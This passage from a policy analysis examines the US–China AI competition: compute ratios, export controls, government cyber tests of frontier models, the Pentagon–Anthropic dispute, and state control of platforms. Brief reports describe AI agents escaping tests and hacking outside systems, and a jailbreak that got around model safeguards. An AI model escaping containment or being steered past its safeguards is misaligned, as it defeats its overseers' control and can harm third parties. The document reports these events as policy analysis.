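China's own manufacturers cannot yet fill the gap. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and the chips perform worse. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, mainly because China has no equivalent of ASML's chipmaking machines. Some chips from the Chinese company Huawei contain parts made by TSMC, so they are poor evidence of what China can produce alone.

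Some people think the controls backfire. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor argued in a piece for the Brookings Institution that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to invent more efficient training methods. He expected China to eventually combine these methods with its own advanced chips. IAPS, which quotes him, replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would sell their chips and governments would tax chip imports. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Villasenor's longer-term point that controls give China a stronger reason to build an industry Washington cannot cut off.

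### The nine-to-one estimate

Forethought estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much AI compute as China (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). This is at the higher end of the available estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | AI supercomputing capacity (75% and 15% of the world total) | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Total compute capacity (77% and 12%) | 6.4 to 1 |
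| Parrack | National AI compute | About 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total operations per second | About 10 to 1 |

RAND published its shares in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* in May 2025, so part of the difference could be real growth in the American lead since then. The rest probably comes from what each analyst counted. To calculate a national total, an analyst has to estimate how many chips of each type exist, multiply by the speed of each type, and assign the result to a country. The last step is particularly difficult for China, because smuggled chips go unreported and a company in Beijing may be using chips in Malaysia. If China had twice the compute that Parrack's ratio implies, the American lead would fall to 4.5 to one, which is still large.

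The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. These estimates are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). Returns diminish because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available.

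Parrack argues that deployment has no such limit. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, it would have about 17 times as much left over as China. With China's total set at 1, the calculation is (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17. This assumes that the United States matches China's research once. If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15.

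### Does computing power turn into better models?

Scaling laws suggest that more compute produces better models, and IAPS notes that this pattern has held for over a decade. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls Chinese developers "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Yet Chinese models are close behind. In October 2026, Parrack estimated that the American lead in AI research and development was only a few months. A more exact estimate is difficult because the gap depends on which tests one uses and how much better the unreleased models are.

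A rough calculation suggests that this is closer than hardware alone would predict. In late 2024, DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, which IAPS attributes to better algorithms and better chips. GPT-4 had come out about 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every 21 months, a developer that uses equally good methods but has r times less compute can match the leader after a delay:

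delay ≈ 21 months × log₁₀(r)

The delay is about 11 months with Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between laboratories and about 20 months with the ninefold gap between countries. The actual lag is apparently shorter, so something else must be helping Chinese developers. They may put more of their chips into training their best models, or learn from American models through distillation. Efficiency may also be improving faster than it did between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

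There is good evidence for that last possibility. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that algorithmic progress had nonetheless been the main source of recent improvements in models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

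About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has smuggled in more than thirty times that many chips. The strongest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, however. In a LessWrong forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable, could have exceeded that figure.

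Kaplan's statement and Epoch AI's figures are compatible, because only a fraction of the chips are ever used to train a frontier model. The others serve customers or run experiments, which researchers use to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Export controls are therefore unlikely to prevent China from training a strong model, but they can reduce how many ideas Chinese researchers can test and how many people and companies Chinese models can serve.

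### Cyber capability as state power

Hacking is the clearest case in which a better AI model gives a state power over others. A government can use the model for espionage or sabotage, and to find weaknesses in its own systems before an enemy does. The government also does not need a factory or an army to use the software.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that often tests models before their release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute had built. The institute spent five months on it, working with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier tests the institute had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find, but this time it left none.

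| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. All twelve attempts succeeded, so the true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%, although the rate on a different network could be much lower.

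Several test conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting with attacks, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, roughly as if an intruder had already got in. However, they had no internet connection or login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute considers its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

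The speed of the change matters at least as much as the result. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Access to these models is unequal. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before its launch, which gave the British government an early look at its capabilities. OpenAI then released it to the public with tighter safeguards. Only approved security users get a more permissive version, through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI monitors their use of it. Early access lets a friendly government and its companies repair their software first, while a rival government has to wait, steal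 the model or build its own.

However, the attacks of late 2026 have mostly not depended on frontier models. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that no large rise in attacks had followed. By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited was new.

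A lead in cyber capability may be powerful but brief. If Chinese developers are a few months behind, the United States and its friends have about that long to use the best models to find weaknesses in their own defences before a rival has similar models. How much they gain depends on whether they fix the weaknesses they find.

### Dependence as leverage

A supplier can also gain power over countries that have no prospect of catching up. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. As AI becomes part of hospitals, banks and power grids, the threat of withdrawing it becomes more serious, and a supplier may not need to state the threat for it to work.

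Just Security considers dependence on foreign AI worse than dependence on oil. Many countries sell commodities, and the American navy and international law protected their transport for decades, while a handful of companies can grant or withdraw access to AI. This contrast is a little too strong, since the same article describes the disruption of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, as the largest in the history of the oil market. A better reason for concern is how quickly a country can lose access to AI. A country that loses its supply of chips keeps the ones it has, but a country that uses a foreign model through the internet could lose it within hours.

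China also has leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earth minerals, which makers of chips and data centres need, and it has already restricted some exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers overseas, but foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of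 Chinese AI* (2026).

Those exemptions fit the way Chinese companies have won users abroad, by publishing their models. But publishing a model gives up most of the power to withhold it. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, though it may miss later versions. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so they keep that power, but cautious governments may avoid them because of it.

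Most countries will have to manage their dependence on foreign computing and AI models. Just Security recommends signing agreements that guarantee access and becoming indispensable at some step of the supply chain, as the Netherlands is in lithography. It cites as a precedent the International Energy Agency, whose members have kept emergency reserves since the 1973 oil crisis. An open-weight model stored on domestic computers could be a modest equivalent for AI. Building domestic AI infrastructure is difficult. Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate important facilities there.

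### Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it?

According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a decisive advantage. In the bank's view, China is competitive in models but puts more weight on rapid adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough, and exports that get other countries to use its technology.

History gives some support to the Chinese bet. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, whether or not they invented them. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States overtook other industrial powers partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could apply new machinery across many industries. AI looks like a technology of this type, so a six-month lead in models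 would do little for a country whose factories and ministries take ten years to use them.

The objection weakens the case for a lead in models much more than the case for a lead in compute. Running AI for a whole economy takes an enormous number of chips, and RAND argues that China's shortage limits both its deployment at home and the AI services it can sell abroad. So a country that wants to win through adoption also needs compute, unless small, efficient models turn out to be enough for most work. They may well be enough for answering customers' questions, but are less likely to be enough for scientific research or cyber defence, where a stronger model can succeed every time at a task that a weaker one never completes. GPT-6 Astra did so on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed.

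How long an advantage lasts depends on what a rival would have to do to remove it. The American lead in compute should last for several years if China still cannot make advanced lithography machines and Washington enforces its export controls. It would shrink sooner if smuggling grew or another administration sold better chips to China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, expects Chinese companies to catch up by 2028 if the United States does not tighten its restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls it hubris for Americans to believe that Washington can "lock in" a lead.

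A lead in models is less secure, because a competitor can copy published methods, distil a model or steal the file that contains it. Parrack thinks such copying could erase much of the American lead overnight, and cites 2024 RAND research to argue that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves from a determined state. The lead could last longer if the laboratories improved their security and AI began to do most AI research, since the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers. Even then, by Parrack's figures, 3.5 times the computing power would make a laboratory's research less than twice as fast.

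## Do states control the platforms, or the platforms the states?

Companies own most of the chips and models behind the American lead, so the US government can use that lead only if they cooperate or it can compel them. Miailhe's "digital empires" combined states and companies without settling which was in charge. Four later accounts differ on this question.

### Four accounts

In a 2021 essay, the political scientist Ian Bremmer described the world as "technopolar". He argued that a few technology companies had become powers in their own right because they set the rules in the digital spaces where people increasingly live and work. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president, and they did not need any government's permission to do so.

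Rikap and Lundvall call companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft "intellectual monopolies" because their profits rest on lasting control of knowledge that others helped to produce. These companies publish a lot of research with universities but share very few patents with them. A government that paid for the basic science may therefore have to buy the results back, becoming more dependent on the companies each time.

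Rolf and Schindler see a partnership between states and platforms, which they call "state platform capitalism". The American and Chinese governments use their platforms to extend their power abroad, and the platforms rely on those governments for contracts, subsidies and protection from foreign regulators. They acknowledge that platforms quarrel with their home governments but consider the quarrels minor.

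In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) argues that states are breaking up the global digital economy because private companies have become too powerful. He calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords", which governments can contain or co-opt but never fully control. For example, Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the standard for AI development, so Nvidia in effect makes rules for developers everywhere. International trade law constrains states but has little power over companies. Governments therefore either act alone, through measures such as export controls and bans, or form "techno-blocs", which are selective alliances of states and companies.

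None of the four came with a test, so the predictions below are partly inferences.

| Account | What should happen when a government and a platform disagree | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technopolar world | The platform often gets its way | A government stops a leading platform at little cost to itself |
| Intellectual monopolies | The government gives way, and more so over time | The government easily switches to another supplier |
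| State platform capitalism | They settle, because each needs the other against foreign rivals | A long and damaging conflict between a platform and its own government |
| Digital disintegration | The government asserts control, alone or through a bloc | Governments restrict technology for reasons that have little to do with private power |

A government can pressure a company through laws, purchasing, licences and national security powers. A company can withhold infrastructure, use expertise that officials lack, move its capital elsewhere, or lobby. How well these measures work depends largely on whether the other side has an alternative. In 2022 SpaceX refused to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine had no comparable service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit over its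 surveillance of Palestinians, but the unit could move its data to another provider.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The clearest test of a government against one of its own platforms is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI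 enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

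Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply chain laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February, and a label under a procurement law that Congress passed to prevent sabotage | A second label, under a 2018 supply chain security law |
| Early decision | March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
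| Main decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Measures blocked, though the Pentagon may choose another supplier | Label in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The two courts saw the risk differently. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that its usage policy is a contractual promise it cannot technically enforce. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that it might supply a sabotaged update. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and ruled that they had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

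The appeals court deferred to Hegseth. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. At the hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the black-box argument could justify excluding any AI supplier that officials stopped trusting.

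Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Thayer objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. An army needs to know in advance what its equipment will do, but this is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows.

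The choice of legal power mattered because it affected how much money Anthropic stood to lose. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The company told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times as much. Most of the pressure on the company came from the threat to its business with military contractors. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the Justice Department retreated on this point, conceding that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

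The government also kept working with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the California label, the Pentagon's lead negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Anthropic's Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

So far neither side has made the other give in. The Pentagon has not got Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic has lost a customer. Hegseth could risk the fight because, as he told the company, he had "many other vendors to choose from". The industry was less divided than OpenAI's deal suggests. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the trade association TechNet and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

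The case is still open. Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

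### Voluntary vetting and a compulsory order

Mythos also changed the White House's general AI policy. The Trump administration had mostly left developers alone to avoid slowing them down in the race with China. Anthropic then held Mythos back from the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on vetting such models, and *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) describes the order as an about-face.

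The order is mild. Officials draw up a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

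Ten days later, the same administration used a much stronger power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it saw no other way to comply, Fortune (2026) reported. The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way for users to get around the models' safeguards. The models were offline for more than two weeks, and the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

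This is the strongest American evidence against the technopolar view. A letter from one department forced a leading company to withdraw its best products within hours, whereas months of Pentagon pressure had not changed two clauses in a contract. Export controls worked so well partly because Anthropic could not keep selling while it argued. They were also imprecise, since American customers lost access too.

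Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme by the 1 August deadline but did not release them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in the document or who had seen it. Officials met the top technology companies three days after the deadline, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described some of the contents. The plan was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

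Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, because they had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. The exemption for cheaper open models weakens that argument somewhat, but the argument still applies to small developers whose models approach the threshold, because they cannot find out where it is.

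On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The pairing could matter because Clayton oversees the spy agencies and the commission enforces competition and consumer law. But Trump did not say what powers the force would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, and the force is to consult AI companies along with consumer, religious and public interest groups (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). So far, the announcement is better evidence that AI companies have access to the government than that the government controls them.

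### China's platforms after the crackdown

The Chinese government can go further because no independent court is likely to stop it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell exclusively on its site. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, and within days the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app.

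Observers often present the Ant episode as revenge for the speech, and the timing supports them. The regulators also had a real complaint. Banks and investors carried about 98% of the credit that Ant arranged, so they would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. None of the companies resisted in public. Ma largely disappeared from view, and Didi left the New York exchange within a year.

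The Chinese government can ruin any company, but it needs some of them to succeed. The campaign cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, and the government later eased off as growth slowed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting of entrepreneurs.

The Chinese state now directs AI more routinely. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. State-backed investors hold "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that carry special rights, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In 2025 officials reportedly told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to buy. This is a good test of state control, because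 the companies wanted the chips and the government wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers. The draft export controls of October 2026 would also give the government a say in where companies deploy their models abroad.

### Europe regulates other people's platforms

The European Union has extensive laws but few large platforms of its own. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell in Europe. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, losing the European market would do more harm than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion.

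The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on 4 December, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. The act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have to show that the tests involved models already on the market, or that a developer's duties extend to models it has not released.

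Europe's strongest power, withdrawing AI models from its market, is also its hardest to use. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI, but if the Commission withdrew both companies' models, European businesses would be left with Google, much smaller European developers such as Mistral, and Chinese open-weight models. A withdrawal might also provoke Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, an example of the protection from foreign regulators that Rolf and Schindler describe.

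Governments that care more about getting AI infrastructure than regulating it have found it easier to join a bloc. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge data centre campus where OpenAI and other American companies would build, using chips that needed US government approval. The Emirates supplied land, energy and capital. This arrangement, which included companies from the start, is close to Weymouth's definition of a techno-bloc.

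### Lobbying with the race

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg prepared to cite China as an argument against breaking up Facebook, and other companies have since made the race part of their lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies could not train on copyrighted works. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Nvidia argues that the United States will stay ahead by selling chips to China, because Chinese developers will then keep relying on American technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for selling fewer. All three accept that there is a race but disagree about how to win it, and each recommends a policy that suits its business. That is a good reason to give their claims less weight, though it does not prove that any of them is insincere.

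The executive order on vetting gives some idea of how well the argument works. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the change followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) attributes the delay to Trump's concern that the order could dull America's technological edge. The timing suggests that the lobbying helped, though Trump had held similar views for years and may have needed little persuading. He still signed a narrower order, because officials could point to the danger posed by Mythos.

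In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years for the sake of competitiveness. That November the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI.

### Which account fits where

State platform capitalism fits China best, if one treats the state as the senior partner. It also describes American policy abroad, where Washington threatens foreign regulators on its companies' behalf and approves chips for their overseas projects. It fits less well inside the United States, where the government's conflict with Anthropic has lasted most of a year and has involved the president, two courts and an order that shut down the company's best models.

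Weymouth's account fits the European Union, where officials are trying to govern powerful companies based elsewhere. It is less convincing as an explanation of American export controls. The October 2022 controls targeted China's military, and they restricted Nvidia because it made the chips, not because it had become too powerful.

Bremmer's technopolar world exists mainly where a government has no alternative supplier, as Ukraine found with Starlink. Rikap and Lundvall help explain why American officials kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while others called it a threat, since few organisations had comparable expertise. But the Pentagon found a substitute for Claude within hours, and Chinese developers are only months behind, so the monopoly part of their theory looks weak for AI models, though much stronger for Nvidia.

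All four accounts tend to treat "the state" as a single actor, but American policy in 2026 does not look like the work of one. The Pentagon tried to expel Anthropic while the White House courted it, the Commerce Department shut down the company's models ten days after the president had chosen a voluntary scheme, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the company. The accounts also do not explain what would happen if one company built a model that no rival could match. The Pentagon would then have no other vendor to turn to, and would be more tempted to carry out Hegseth's unused threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

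## Is there really a race?

Competition is a race only if the rivals want the same thing, it matters who gets it first, and each changes its pace because of the others. Two newspapers in the same city can compete for years without racing, because neither expects to reach a point at which it has won.

American leaders take the race for granted. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. China's government rejects this way of talking. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering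 over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

Each government's position serves its interests. Trump wants few rules for American companies and can justify that by pointing to a race. China is behind and short of chips, so it gains if other countries come to see American efforts to stay ahead as illegitimate. The two governments' actions are better evidence of whether there is a race than their statements.

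### The critics' case

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They did not call the talk baseless. Companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

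Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He thinks the real race is between American companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a person.

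*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China has not entered the race.

The critics also point to who benefits from the claim that there is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government in 2017, warning intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bargain in which officials and companies present weaker privacy and security as temporary and the resulting lead as lasting. Such motives are a reason to check the claim, but they don't show that it is false.

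Another objection is that nobody has said where the race ends. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen things in which a country could lead, including cyber defence, robotics and the number of people who use AI, and notes that different countries could lead in each. This is a good argument against slogans about "winning AI", but a weaker one against the existence of a race. Arms races have no finish line either, and a race needs only an early lead that is hard to reverse.

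### What Washington wants

The American aim has changed with the president. Under Biden, wanting to reach AGI before China was reportedly a significant motive for the chip export controls, according to an essay in The Wire China. According to Transformer, these ideas became popular among officials at the time: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

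Trump's advisers have been more sceptical. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China makes some sense as a way to keep the world on American technology, but very little if the aim is to reach AGI before China does. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. The government tightened other controls in November 2026, so it may not have decided which of these aims to pursue.

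### What Beijing wants

China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. According to Transformer, it aims to spread AI across industries and treats the economy and the country's demographic problems as the most urgent concerns. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase is ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

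Published plans are limited evidence, since a government that was secretly racing could publish the same ones. Transformer offers a better test: Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which it would probably need for a serious state-led AGI project and which would be hard to hide. But Washington has not pooled its companies' chips either. If the American government can race by leaving the work to OpenAI and Anthropic, then China's could do so by leaving it to Alibaba and DeepSeek. (The article's author is also writing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent.)

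But China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 suggests that it has some interest in racing. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, agreed that "race" is an oversimplification but thought the idea was more "baked into" the dynamic in China, whereas American politicians used it more to justify policies. Neither man saw superintelligence as Beijing's overriding goal. At least one senior Chinese official seems more worried about AI than eager for it. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control over it, according to *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026).

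There is no good evidence that both governments want to be first to superintelligence, but much better evidence that both want secure supplies of chips and foreign customers for their technology.

### Does it matter which country is first?

In a 2026 analysis for the Austrian institute oiip, Johannes Späth says the United States and China are in a race. He calls their contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them dominates. The analysis's subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", refers to everyone else. A country such as Austria can get AI that is good enough for its purposes without building a frontier model, so it would waste money by trying to win.

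Späth also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about the superpowers. If second place gets much the same capability a few months later, the leader is only a few months ahead. That lead could matter a great deal in a war or a hacking campaign, but it would settle who dominates the century only if others stopped catching up.

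In the contest for markets, offering a cheap product early may matter more than having the best one. Edelman compares China's inexpensive open models with its success in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States also built 5G networks, but its security officials despaired at the networks' reliance on foreign-made hardware.

### How the two governments react to each other

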